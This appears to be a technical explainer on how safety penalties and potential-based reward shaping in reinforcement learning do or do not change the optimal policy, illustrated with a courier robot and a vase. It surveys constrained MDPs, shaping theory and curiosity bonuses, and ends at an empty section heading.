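# When Safety Terms in a Reward Change the Optimal Policy

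## What it means for a safety term to change the optimum

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game, a warehouse or a road, and receives a number, the reward, after each action. A training algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to maximise the total reward. The rewards therefore determine which behaviour counts as best, and it is easy to set them slightly wrong. The usual fix is to add a penalty or bonus to the reward, such as a penalty for collisions or a bonus for keeping a distance. A safety term is any bonus or penalty that a designer adds to the task reward to make behaviour safer.

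Adding a safety term to the reward changes the sum that the algorithm maximises. The behaviour that maximises the new sum may be the same as before, the safer one the designer intended, or one that nobody wanted, such as a delivery robot never leaving its bay.

### Rewards, returns and policies

Researchers model these problems as a Markov decision process, or MDP. A state describes whatever affects what happens next, such as the robot's position and whether it still has the parcel. In each state the agent picks an action, and the environment gives a reward and moves to a next state, sometimes by chance. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha et al., 2025) defines an MDP as a tuple $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, r, \gamma)$, which contains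 the states, the actions, the transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the reward function $r(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 1$ there is no discounting, which suits tasks that end after a fixed time.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives, for every state, the probability of each action. The return of one run is the discounted sum of its rewards, and the expected return of a policy is the average over all the runs it might produce:

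$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

The optimal policies are those with the highest expected return, $\Pi^* = \arg\max_\pi J(\pi)$. This is a set because ties are common. A robot that has to go two squares north and one square east can make the three moves in any order.

Now add a safety term $F$ to the reward at every step. Expectations add, so the new objective splits neatly:

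$$J_F(\pi) = J(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, F_t\Big].$$

The second part is the safety term's expected total under $\pi$. If this total is the same for every policy, the term leaves their ranking unchanged, however it spreads that total over the steps. Potential-based shaping, which adds the change in a number assigned to each state, relies on this. If the total differs between policies, the term shifts some relative to others, and whether the top of the ranking changes depends on how large those shifts are compared with the existing gaps between policies.

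### The courier example

A robot starts in a bay with one parcel to deliver. It receives a reward of −1 for each step of travel, 10 for delivery, and 0 for waiting. The episode ends after 20 steps, and rewards are not discounted. The short route passes a vase, which the robot knocks over one time in ten. Knocking it over doesn't prevent the delivery or change the task reward.

| Behaviour | Steps of travel | Task return | Probability of breaking the vase |
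|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 3 | 10 − 3 = 7 | 0.1 |
| Long route | 6 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 0 |
| Waiting in the bay | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every other policy, such as wandering about and then delivering, does worse than one of these three without being any safer. A policy can also randomise, for instance by taking the short route on half of its runs.

These returns are undiscounted, and discounting can change their order. With $\gamma = 0.9$ they become about 5.4, 1.2 and 0, in the same order as before. With $\gamma = 0.8$ they become about 4.0, −0.4 and 0. The long route is now worse than doing nothing, because the delivery reward comes too late to offset the penalty for walking. With the same rewards, the best policy that never breaks the vase is therefore to take the long route in the first case and to stay still in the second. Published work often omits such details. Knox, Allievi and colleagues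 (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined ten papers closely and found only one that thoroughly described its reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and time step.

### Three things a designer may want

We record breakages separately from the reward, as a cost that is 1 when the vase breaks and 0 otherwise. The expected total cost of a policy $\pi$ is $J_c(\pi)$. The vase can break only once, so here $J_c(\pi)$ is the probability that it breaks.

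The **task optimum** is a policy with the highest expected return under the task reward alone. For the courier, this is the short route, which has a return of 7.

The **zero-risk optimum** is the best policy for the task among those that never cause the failure:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr_\pi(\text{failure}) = 0.$$

The courier's best policy among those that never break the vase is the long route, which earns 4. Waiting never breaks the vase either, but it earns 0. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) sets the same target for control systems, which is the best controller among those that avoid a set of failure states for ever. A car already sliding towards the cliff has no zero-risk policy, so the target only makes sense if the system can still avoid failure from where it starts, as the courier can from its bay.

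The **bounded-risk optimum** is the best policy for the task among those whose expected cost stays within a stated limit $d$:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d.$$

This is the standard form of a constrained MDP. Suppose the designer accepts a breakage probability of 0.05. Always taking the short route exceeds this limit, while always taking the long route leaves the allowance unused. The best policy takes each route on half of its runs, for an expected return of 5.5. For any limit $d$ between 0 and 0.1, the best expected return is $4 + 30d$, and the optimal policy takes the short route more often as the limit loosens.

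That policy still breaks one vase in every twenty runs, which the designer agreed to but may not have pictured. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, argue that expected-cost limits are often inappropriate in highly safety-critical domains because they hold only on average. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list seven common ways to write a safety constraint, and small differences in wording matter a good deal. One of the seven requires the total cost of a run to stay below the limit with probability 1, whereas the constrained MDP above bounds only the average. With a limit of 0.05, this version turns the bounded-risk target into the zero-risk one, because a single broken vase costs 1 and so no run may contain any. Where a failure can happen several times in a run, a limit on the expected number of failures is also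 at least as strict as the same limit on the probability of any failure.

The bounded-risk target also differs from the other two in that it cannot always be written as a single reward function for the algorithm to maximise. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) identifies exactly which preferences can be written this way, and shows that a goal with a limit on expected cost can fall outside them. Its counterexample uses four abstract histories, but the courier example also works. With a limit of 0.05, the designer ranks the long route above the short one, because the short one is over the limit. Suppose a coin flip now decides each morning whether the robot works or waits. Long-or-wait returns 2, while short-or-wait returns 3.5 and breaks the vase with probability 0.05. That is within the limit, so the designer now ranks the short route higher. No single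 reward can reproduce this reversal, because under an expected sum the coin flip halves both routes' returns and adds the same amount for waiting to each, which cannot swap their order. The paper traces the problem to an axiom called independence, and a similar example breaks a second axiom, continuity.

### Preserving the optimum and making it safe

Knox and colleagues use the term policy invariance to mean that the set of optimal policies is the same with and without the added reward. Suppose that some task optimum $\pi$ is unsafe, as the short route is, and let $\Pi^*_F$ be the set of optimal policies once the safety term $F$ is in place. Under policy invariance, $\pi$ remains in $\Pi^*_F$, so the property is undesirable in this case, even though it sounds like what a careful designer should demand of a safety term.

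1. If $F$ preserves every task optimum, then $\pi \in \Pi^*_F$, and an unsafe policy is still optimal.
2. If $F$ makes every optimal policy safe, then $\pi \notin \Pi^*_F$, and the optimum has moved.

The argument holds for any environment and any form of the safety term. How often the short route breaks the vase depends on the robot and the room, not on the reward, so changing the reward can only change which route is optimal.

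People do hope that a safety term can make the optimal policy safe while leaving it unchanged. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (2023) lists as an advantage of penalties over constraints that they "potentially maintain the same optimal policy" as the original task, since they neither restrict exploration nor shrink the set of allowed policies. A penalty does leave every policy available, but if the task optimum commits violations and is still optimal after the penalty, the penalty has not made the optimum safe. The two aims are compatible only where the task optimum was already safe, and there the term can at most help during learning. The mildest exception is a tie. If the long route also took 3 steps, any penalty for breakage, however small, would change the set of optimal policies by removing the short route, without reducing task performance.

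So when a task's best policy is unsafe, a safety term has to change the optimum to work. The test should be whether the optimum moves to the intended target and nowhere else, not just whether it changes. Two candidate terms for the courier illustrate the difference.

With a penalty of 50 for breaking the vase, the short route's expected return drops to 7 − 0.1 × 50 = 2, since it has a 0.1 chance of breaking it. The long route and waiting carry no such risk, so their returns stay at 4 and 0. The long route is now optimal overall, as it is among policies that never break the vase.

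Or suppose the designer reasons that moving robots break things, and subtracts a penalty $m$ for each step of travel. The returns for the short route, the long route and waiting become $7 - 3m$, $4 - 6m$ and 0. At $m = 1$ the short route is still optimal. Once $m$ passes 7/3, waiting is optimal. The long route, which the designer wanted, is never optimal, because it has a lower return than the short route before the penalty and takes more steps. Raising the penalty therefore takes the robot straight from breaking vases to not delivering parcels.

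In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) deliberately changed the optimal policy for a simulated robot arm reaching a goal past two pillars. The policy could not observe the pillars' size or exact position. The original collision penalty applied only on contact, while every extra step reduced the reward, so the learned policies passed the pillars with a minimum clearance of 9.6 mm. They then failed when tested with thicker pillars. Hao added a penalty for coming within 80 mm of a pillar's surface, and notes that this term "changes the optimal policy by construction". Clearance rose to 47.9 mm and the path grew about 19% longer. With the term, the arm reached its goal without collision in more than 88% of episodes at every pillar radius from 30 to 55 mm. Without it, the success rate fell below 10% at 55 mm. A good case for a safety term should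 name the behaviour meant to replace the old optimum and measure its drawbacks. Hao did both, though only for one simulated reaching task.

### Silent changes, and learning that merely failed

A term can move the optimum even as training succeeds and reward rises, which makes the change easy to miss. Take the courier with the travel charge at $m = 3$. An untrained robot that wanders for all 20 steps without delivering scores −80. As training goes on, the return climbs and levels off at 0, the highest return this reward allows. Breakages also fall to zero. Both curves look like success, and only a count of deliveries would reveal the problem.

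The learning curve misleads because it usually plots the sum that the algorithm maximises, including the safety term. Knox and colleagues warn that shaping can speed up learning while changing the ranking of policies and lowering the best attainable performance, without the designer noticing. Their survey suggests that few people check for this. Of 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, they judged that at least 13 rewarded ways of driving (staying near the lane centre, not changing lanes) in addition to outcomes. They studied eight of these closely, and none separated the guidance from the true reward or discussed whether it had changed the optimal policies. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, could discourage a car from moving over when a pedestrian behaves erratically at the kerb.

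The opposite mistake is to blame the reward for a failure of the learning algorithm. With the charge of 50 for a broken vase, the long route is optimal. But early in training the robot hits the vase often, and before it has completed the long route even once, it may learn that leaving the bay leads to large penalties. It then stays parked, like the robot with the travel charge, although the optimal policy is the one the designer wanted and the algorithm has simply not found it. Knox and colleagues describe the same problem for cars. With a heavy collision penalty, an algorithm can correctly learn that driving with its current policy is too dangerous and settle on not moving. Massiani and colleagues note more generally that large failure penalties do not harm optimality in theory but can cause poor exploration and numerical problems in practice.

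The two failures need different remedies. More training, a better starting policy or a penalty that grows as the agent improves may help the second robot, but none of these helps the first, because waiting is the best policy under its reward. To tell the two cases apart, a designer can score the intended behaviour by hand under the full reward and compare it with the score for what the agent does. With the breakage charge, the long route scores 4 and waiting scores 0, so learning failed. With the travel charge, the long route scores −14 and waiting still scores 0, so the reward is at fault. Knox and colleagues made a similar comparison without training any agent. They computed the return of a car that drives well and then crashes halfway, and the return of a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions that allowed the comparison gave the crash the higher return.

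Goodall and Belardinelli report a case where a learning failure looks much like a changed optimum. They trained agents on a slippery grid with rewards at coloured squares, and added a potential-based term to the cost signal, which in theory leaves the optimal policies unchanged. With their own method, learning became less stable and converged to a worse policy. A Lagrangian-style learner, which weighs cost against reward by a coefficient, collapsed to the safest possible policy and earned no reward. A second potential-based term, which assigned different values to the states, improved both safety and reward for that same learner. If the theory applies, the first term left the best policy unchanged and the agent failed to learn it, but anyone who saw only the collapsed agent would conclude that the term had made safety worth more than the task.

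Hao's experiment is harder to interpret. Multiplying the collision penalty by 25 to 50, without the proximity penalty, produced a safety margin in only 1 or 2 of 10 training runs. Hao attributes this to the collision penalty being flat outside the obstacle, so that increasing it gives the policy no incentive to keep away. But the pillars in this task drift at random and the policy cannot observe them, so a policy that passes very close to them should sometimes hit one, and a much heavier penalty ought to make some extra distance worthwhile. Most of those runs may never have reached the optimum of their reward. The result is good evidence that the heavier penalty does not work in practice, but weaker evidence about where its optimum lies.

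Poor learning can also hide a bad optimum. An agent that trains briefly or explores badly may never find the policy that exploits a flawed term. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers typically tune a reward on short training runs, then train for longer once they settle on it. If so, the flaw would appear only after tuning has stopped.

### Which tool for which purpose

Much of the trouble starts when a designer uses one kind of reward term for every purpose. A designer who only wants faster learning should use a term that leaves the optimal policy unchanged. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) notes that potential-based shaping comes with a theoretical guarantee of this. Because it preserves the optimum, potential-based shaping cannot rule out a failure that the optimal policy for the task commits. To prevent such a failure, the designer can put a shield between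 the agent and the environment that blocks or replaces unsafe actions before they take effect, or can try a penalty large enough that the failure is never worthwhile.

Penalties are the most popular choice and the easiest to misjudge. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) observes that badly tuned weights either fail to prevent violations or produce overcautious policies. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, adds that a fixed penalty turns a hard requirement into a soft trade-off, and gives a one-variable problem in which no penalty coefficient recovers the constrained solution. A designer who has a specific limit in mind is better off imposing it as a constraint.

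Sometimes, though, there is a real trade-off. If the vase is worth 20 and anyone can buy another, the short route's true value is 7 − 0.1 × 20 = 5, which beats the long route's 4, so the robot should keep taking the short route even though it breaks the vase one time in ten. The penalty here accounts for a loss that the task reward left out, and the robot should take the route that is optimal under the corrected reward, whichever route that is.

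| Purpose | Tool | Where the optimum should end up | Courier example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster learning | Potential-based shaping | At the task optimum, as before | Short route, learned sooner |
| Ruling out a failure | Shield, or a large enough failure penalty | At the zero-risk optimum | Long route |
| Limiting a risk | Constrained MDP | At the bounded-risk optimum | With a limit of 0.05, each route on half of the runs |
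| Pricing a trade-off | Fixed penalty equal to the real loss | At the optimum of the corrected task reward | With a vase worth 20, the short route |

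## Adding guidance that leaves the optimum unchanged

The courier robot learns slowly at first, because almost everything it tries is penalised and the reward doesn't show whether it is getting closer to a delivery. Designers often respond by rewarding progress along the way, which is known as reward shaping. Improvised progress rewards have a poor record. For example, a simulated cyclist rewarded for riding towards its goal learned to ride in circles. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out the form such a reward must take to guide learning without changing which policies are optimal, whatever the environment.

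The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and pays the agent the change in potential at each step:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The agent gets a bonus for moving to a state of higher potential and a penalty for moving back down. The potential might measure closeness to the goal or the number of subgoals reached so far, but the guarantee holds for any bounded potential, even a poorly chosen one. According to the 2025 lecture notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus proved a similar result in 1975, before the idea became well known, and called it the transformation method.

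### Why the ranking of policies survives

Add up the shaping rewards over a run that visits the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The potential of each intermediate state enters the sum twice, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves. The two terms have the same discount factor, so they cancel, leaving only terms for the start state, which the agent doesn't control, and the end state. If the run never ends, $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the end term shrinks to zero. Every policy that starts in $s_0$ then loses exactly $\Phi(s_0)$, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Conversely, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a change to the reward must be potential shaping if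 it shifts the return of every run from a given state by the same constant.

The same result holds for each decision separately. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected return of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits this return into the next reward and the value of whatever state follows:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big].$$

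Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the original paper, gives the proof in two moves. Subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, then add and subtract $\gamma\Phi(s')$ inside the expectation:

$$Q(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + \underbrace{\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)}_{F} + \gamma \max_{a'}\big(Q(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big)\big].$$

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward $r + F$, with $Q - \Phi$ in the place of $Q$. The equation has only one solution, so

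$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s).$$

Within a state, every action loses the same amount, so the best action stays the best. The identity also holds for the value of any fixed policy. A policy that falls 0.5 short of the optimum in some state before shaping still falls 0.5 short afterwards, which matters because trained agents are rarely exactly optimal. Without discounting, the proof also requires that every policy eventually reaches a state that it can't leave and that gives no further reward, and that the potential of that state is 0.

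Improvised bonuses usually go wrong in loops, but these shaping rewards can't make a loop more attractive. With $\gamma = 1$, the shaping rewards around a loop add up to zero because it begins and ends in the same state. With discounting, a loop can earn positive shaping rewards, but the discounted total over the whole run is $-\Phi(s)$ from any starting state $s$, whatever the agent does. For example, a robot that stands still in a state with potential −10, with $\gamma = 0.9$, receives $0.9 \times (-10) + 10 = 1$ at every step, which is worth $1/(1 - 0.9) = 10$ over an endless run. A robot that walks away also collects 10 in shaping rewards over the rest of its run. A learner that has so far seen only the early rewards may take a while to find out that standing still has no advantage.

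The discount factor in the formula is easy to forget. A programmer who writes $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for a task with $\gamma = 0.99$ adds an extra $0.01\,\Phi(s')$ to the reward at every step. An agent that stays in a state with potential 100 therefore receives an extra reward of 1 per step, and nothing later cancels it.

### The courier with a potential

Suppose the courier's bay has a potential of 8, the two squares on the short route have potentials of 9 and 10, and the potential is 0 wherever a run ends, again without discounting. The three steps of the short route then give shaping rewards of 1, 1 and −10. Added to the task rewards of −1, −1 and 9, these make 0, 0 and −1, so the short route returns −1 instead of 7. The long route's return drops from 4 to −4. Waiting gets no shaping reward for 19 steps, then loses 8 when the time runs out and the potential falls to 0, so it returns −8.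 Each behaviour's return is 8 lower, so their order is unchanged.

The short route is still optimal, and it still breaks the vase in one run out of ten. Other potentials would not help, because by the end of the run the robot gets back any points it loses to them. Suppose the designer gives the first square, which is beside the vase, a potential of −100. The robot loses 108 when it steps onto that square and gains 110 when it steps off. Giving the −100 to every state in which the vase is broken doesn't help either, because the robot loses the points when the vase breaks and gets them back when the run ends.

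### What happens with any other form

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, which people often misquote. For any added reward $F$ that is not potential-based, there are some transition probabilities and some task reward for which adding $F$ changes the set of optimal policies. A particular $F$ may still do no harm in a particular task. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* states in its abstract that other transformations "may yield suboptimal policies" unless the designer assumes more about the environment.

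A penalty of 1 for each step the courier robot travels is not potential-based, because it can only lower the robot's return, but it leaves the short route optimal in the original building. If construction closes that route, the long route should become optimal, since it returns 4 under the task reward. With the same penalty, it returns −2, so the robot stays in its bay.

In its 1999 form the result covers only a designer who knows nothing about the environment, so that any action might lead from any state to any other. Most designers know more than that. Someone training a robot on a grid, for example, knows that it can't jump across the room, even if they aren't sure where the walls are. In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) extend the result to many cases of partial knowledge. They start from a list of the transitions that might be possible, and call a shaping term optimality-preserving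 if it leaves the optimal policies unchanged for every task reward and every environment that fits the list. Potential shaping with bounded potentials is still the only such term, provided that whenever a state could lead to two different next states, the list allows an environment where the agent can choose between them.

Their work also yields a test that a designer can run on reward code. The designer takes two two-step paths with the same start and end, such as north then east and east then north, and compares the total discounted shaping reward along each. If the totals differ, the term is not potential-based. A penalty of 1 for entering the square beside the vase fails because one path crosses that square and the other goes round it. Passing the test proves that the term is potential-based only if any two steps from the same state can be completed to such a pair of paths.

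### Changes that are harmless in one environment

A designer who knows the environment exactly has more freedom. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe every reward change that preserves the set of optimal policies when the transition probabilities and the discount factor are fixed. A new reward $R_2$ has the same optimal policies as $R_1$ exactly when some function $\Psi$ on states satisfies

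$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_2(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Psi(s')\big] \le \Psi(s) \quad \text{for all } s, a,$$

with equality for the actions that are optimal under $R_1$ and for no others. Here $\Psi$ is the value of each state under the new reward. The optimal actions must earn all of that value and every other action must earn less, but the designer may choose the values and the size of the gaps freely. As a recipe this is of limited use, since anyone who could check the condition would already have to know which actions are optimal.

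Preserving the optimum may not be enough. If the courier receives a penalty of 5 for setting out on the long route, the short route stays optimal at 7, but the long route falls from 4 to −1, below waiting. An agent that never discovers the short route will then prefer waiting in its bay to making a safe delivery. Similarly, Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the order of all policies, because practical algorithms often fail to find the best one. Far fewer reward changes preserve this order than preserve the optimum. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) gives the exact condition: two rewards order all policies alike if and only if they differ by potential shaping, multiplication by a positive constant, and what these papers call S'-redistribution.

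S'-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same. It can look just like a safety term. Suppose the courier loses 9 when it breaks the vase and gains 1 when it passes the vase without breaking it. With a breakage probability of 0.1, the expected addition is $0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 9 = 0$, so the term has no effect on which route is best, even though the penalty for breaking the vase is nine times the reward for passing it safely.

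If the same robot moves to a building where the short route breaks the vase half the time, the term averages −4. The short route then returns 3, and the long route, which returns 4, becomes the better choice. This change is welcome, but nobody designed it. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, for any actions whose transition probabilities differ between two environments, a redistribution that is neutral in one environment can produce any expected reward in the other. Potential shaping avoids this problem because the proof that it preserves the optimum does not depend on the transition probabilities. A designer who trains in a simulator and deploys in a real building therefore has good reason to prefer potential shaping to reward changes that are harmless only in the simulator.

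### Endings with a potential of their own

In practice, almost every training run ends, either because the agent finishes or because time runs out. The end term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ then no longer vanishes by itself. It acts as an extra reward for ending the run in $s_N$, and an agent can often choose where to end.

In the courier example above, the potential dropped to 0 when time ran out. A programmer could easily forget to set it to 0, since the robot is still standing in the bay and the bay has a potential of 8. If the final state keeps that potential, waiting returns 0, which is more than the −1 for delivery.

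| Behaviour | Task return | Shaped, potential 0 at every ending | Shaped, time-out state keeps potential 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 7 | −1 | −1 |
| Long route | 4 | −4 | −4 |
| Waiting in the bay | 0 | −8 | 0 |

Waiting becomes optimal if the leftover potential exceeds 7, the gap between the short route and waiting. Guidance that would otherwise be harmless then rewards doing nothing, because the final step was handled incorrectly.

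Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a starker example. An agent can end its run in a state with reward 0 and potential 1000, or in one with reward 100 and potential 10. The shaped rewards for entering them are $1000\gamma$ and $100 + 10\gamma$, so the agent prefers the zero-reward state whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 10/99, which covers nearly every discount factor in use. Grześ had earlier proposed setting the shaping reward to zero on the last step, but that doesn't solve the problem, because the same mismatch can arise one step earlier. Setting the *potential* to zero in whatever state a run stops does solve it, and this applies even when the run stops because of a time limit. The same state can keep its ordinary potential in runs that pass through it.

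### Advice about actions

Some advice concerns actions, such as "turn left at the shelf", and a number attached to a state can't express it directly. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan therefore extended potentials in 2003 to pairs of a state and an action. The same algebra now gives $Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s,a)$, so the amount subtracted depends on the action. Suppose a designer recommends the short route by giving its first step a potential of 4 and everything else a potential of 0. The short route's return drops to 3 while the long route's stays at 4, which makes the long route optimal. To restore the original optimum, the agent has to add $\Phi(s,a)$ back to its estimates whenever it chooses an action.

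In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues introduced dynamic potential-based advice, which was meant to let an adviser supply any reward without changing the optimal policy. The method learns a matching potential while the agent trains. They argued that if this potential starts at zero, the agent's value estimates need no correction. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020), which Harutyunyan co-authored, showed that this is wrong. The estimates are off by the current potential, not the initial one, so starting at zero protects only the first decision.

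The flaw had gone unnoticed because the original experiments used only good advice. Behboudian and colleagues tried bad advice on a grid of four squares, where the adviser gave the agent a reward of 1 for every move away from the goal. An agent without advice learned the shortest path. An agent using the 2015 method never learned it, even when they raised its initial rate of random exploration from 0.1 to 0.3 and 0.5. With the current potential added back, the agent found the shortest path despite the bad advice.

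When they then gave the corrected agent good advice, it learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Their explanation is that helpful advice makes the learned potential increasingly negative. The correction uses the latest, most negative value, while the rewards the agent has already learned from used earlier, less negative ones. The difference penalizes the actions the adviser recommends. The corrected method therefore still guarantees that the optimal policy is unchanged, but it loses the faster learning that advice was meant to provide.

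### Potentials and rewards that change during training

A designer may want to update a state's potential as the agent learns. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged if the shaping reward is $\gamma\Phi_{t+1}(s') - \Phi_t(s)$, where the subscripts give the time at which the agent arrives in each state. The potential subtracted when the agent leaves a state is then the same one that was added when it arrived, so the two cancel. If the potential of a square rises from 5 to 8 while the robot stands on it, and the program subtracts the new value when the robot leaves, the two no longer cancel and the robot loses 3 for visiting the square.

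Replay causes the same problem on a larger scale. Many algorithms store past steps with their rewards and train on them again later. If a stored reward includes an old potential, a training batch can mix steps from different versions of $\Phi$. For example, one step adds the old value for entering a square, and another subtracts the new value for leaving it. This problem doesn't arise with a fixed potential, but if the potential changes, the program should store the plain task reward and recompute the shaping term using a single version of $\Phi$ for the whole batch. Even then, the agent's value estimates will lag behind, since every change to the potential shifts the values it is trying to learn.

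Reward normalisation rescales rewards to a convenient range. Dividing all rewards by the same positive constant is harmless. Dividing by a running estimate that drifts during training is riskier, because the bonus for entering a state and the penalty for leaving it may be divided by different numbers and no longer cancel. Subtracting a running average can be worse. Suppose delivery ends the courier's run and the average reward so far is −1 per step. Subtracting that average adds 1 to every step, which raises the return to 10 for both routes and to 20 for waiting, which lasts 20 steps, so waiting becomes better than either route. Clipping also breaks the cancellation. With the potentials used above and every reward limited to the range from −1 to 1, the short route still returns −1, but the loss of 8 for waiting shrinks to 1, so the two behaviours tie.

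Researchers are still working out how far the classical guarantee carries over to modern training systems. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of methods that adapt the reward during training, and discusses how the guarantee depends on replay, learned value estimates and normalisation. The review treats the relation between the speed of adaptation and the learner's stability as an open question.

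### Fading the advice out

After finding the flaw in the 2015 method, Behboudian and colleagues proposed a simpler one, policy invariant explicit shaping, or PIES. It leaves the reward alone. The agent learns its ordinary value estimates $Q(s,a)$ from the task reward, and separately learns $A(s,a)$, an estimate of how much the adviser would pay in the long run. It then picks the action that maximises

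$$Q(s,a) + \xi A(s,a),$$

where the weight $\xi$ starts at 1 and falls in equal steps to 0. Once it reaches 0, the advice has no influence and the agent is solving the original task. This needs no clever cancellation, and it works for advice of any form.

On the four-square grid, PIES reached the shortest path even with the bad adviser. With good advice, it sped up learning slightly there, and more clearly on a 400-square grid and in balancing a pole on a cart, where the corrected 2015 method gave no such benefit. But Behboudian and colleagues chose the speed of the fade to suit the advice. On the small grid, the weight fell to zero over 5 episodes for the bad adviser and 50 for the good one. Someone who doesn't know beforehand whether the advice is good can't tune the fade this way, so learning may take longer, although the final optimum stays the same.

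### Taking the bonus back

Curiosity bonuses are harder than advice to add without changing the optimal policy. In games with very rare rewards, researchers often give the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, a technique known as intrinsic motivation. These bonuses can dominate the agent's behavior. For example, an agent that earns a bonus for whatever it fails to predict may stop to watch a screen of random images. The bonuses also depend on everything the agent has seen during training, so a fixed potential on states can't represent them.

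*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory to potentials that depend on any variables. The optimal policies stay the same if, for every time $t$, the expected value of what remains after the cancellation, $\gamma^{N-t}\Phi_N - \Phi_t$, does not depend on the action at time $t$. The two terms may each depend on that action, as long as their expected effects cancel.

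Their method, potential-based intrinsic motivation, uses this freedom to give the agent its curiosity bonuses as usual and then subtract them all at the last step of the run. A variant also subtracts a running average from each bonus, so that the agent has less reason to delay the final subtraction. The method assumes that later actions can't affect a bonus the agent has already received. In two small test environments, one with a locked door and key and one with a path beside a cliff, it kept the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy and in some cases sped up training.

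Discounting causes trouble in long runs, because a deduction at the end must be larger than the bonus by a factor of $1/\gamma^{N-1}$ to cancel it. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a run of 1000 steps, that factor is about 23,000. The same research group later tested the method on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which an agent must get many actions right before it scores. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* reports that the agent never scored a point. The final deductions overwhelmed everything else it might have learned. A more general version that subtracts each bonus after a fixed delay did best with a delay of one step, but still scored less than an agent with the plain curiosity bonus and no guarantee of an unchanged optimum.

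PIES did well in the same game at first. Its curiosity bonus faded to zero halfway through training, and as the bonus neared zero, the scores fell quickly and never recovered. The agent still needed the curiosity bonus when the guarantee took effect. A theorem about the optimal policy is of little use to an agent that has no realistic chance of finding that policy. In this game, using the bonus unmodified, which can change the optimum, led to better play than any of the older methods that preserve it.

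### Trimming the bonus only where it matters

All of these methods either make the bonus's total effect independent of the agent's actions or remove it, which is stricter than keeping the optimum unchanged requires. If the courier earns an extra 2 for taking the long route, it earns 6 instead of 4, which is still less than 7, so the optimum stays the same. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* proves that some harmless bonuses of this kind can't come from any potential that satisfies the earlier condition, and proposes a method, ADOPS, that allows them.

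ADOPS keeps separate estimates of the value from the task and the value from the bonus. If the bonus would make an action that is worse for the task look at least as good as the others, ADOPS reduces the bonus until it no longer does. If an action that is good for the task would otherwise look worse than another, ADOPS raises its bonus. Suppose the courier's bonus for the long route were 4, raising that route's value to 8. In its ideal form, with exact values, ADOPS would cut the bonus to just under 3, leaving the short route ahead.

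In *Montezuma's Revenge*, ADOPS and two variants finished with higher average scores than the older optimum-preserving methods, over 20 training runs each. The best variant phases the correction in gradually, because the value estimates are poor early in training. It also beat the plain curiosity bonus (p = 0.038). These results are encouraging, but they come from one game. The researchers also compared several variants, so the evidence for an improvement over the plain bonus is weaker than the evidence for an improvement over the older methods.

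The guarantee is also weaker than the classical one. Potential shaping preserves the optimum as a matter of algebra, however inaccurate the agent's value estimates are. The guarantee for the practical version of ADOPS requires value estimates that become accurate and a learning algorithm that never settles on a policy when changing one action in one state would clearly improve it. The first requirement is more worrying, because an agent that has barely explored part of the environment will have poor value estimates there.

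### What shaping can do for safety

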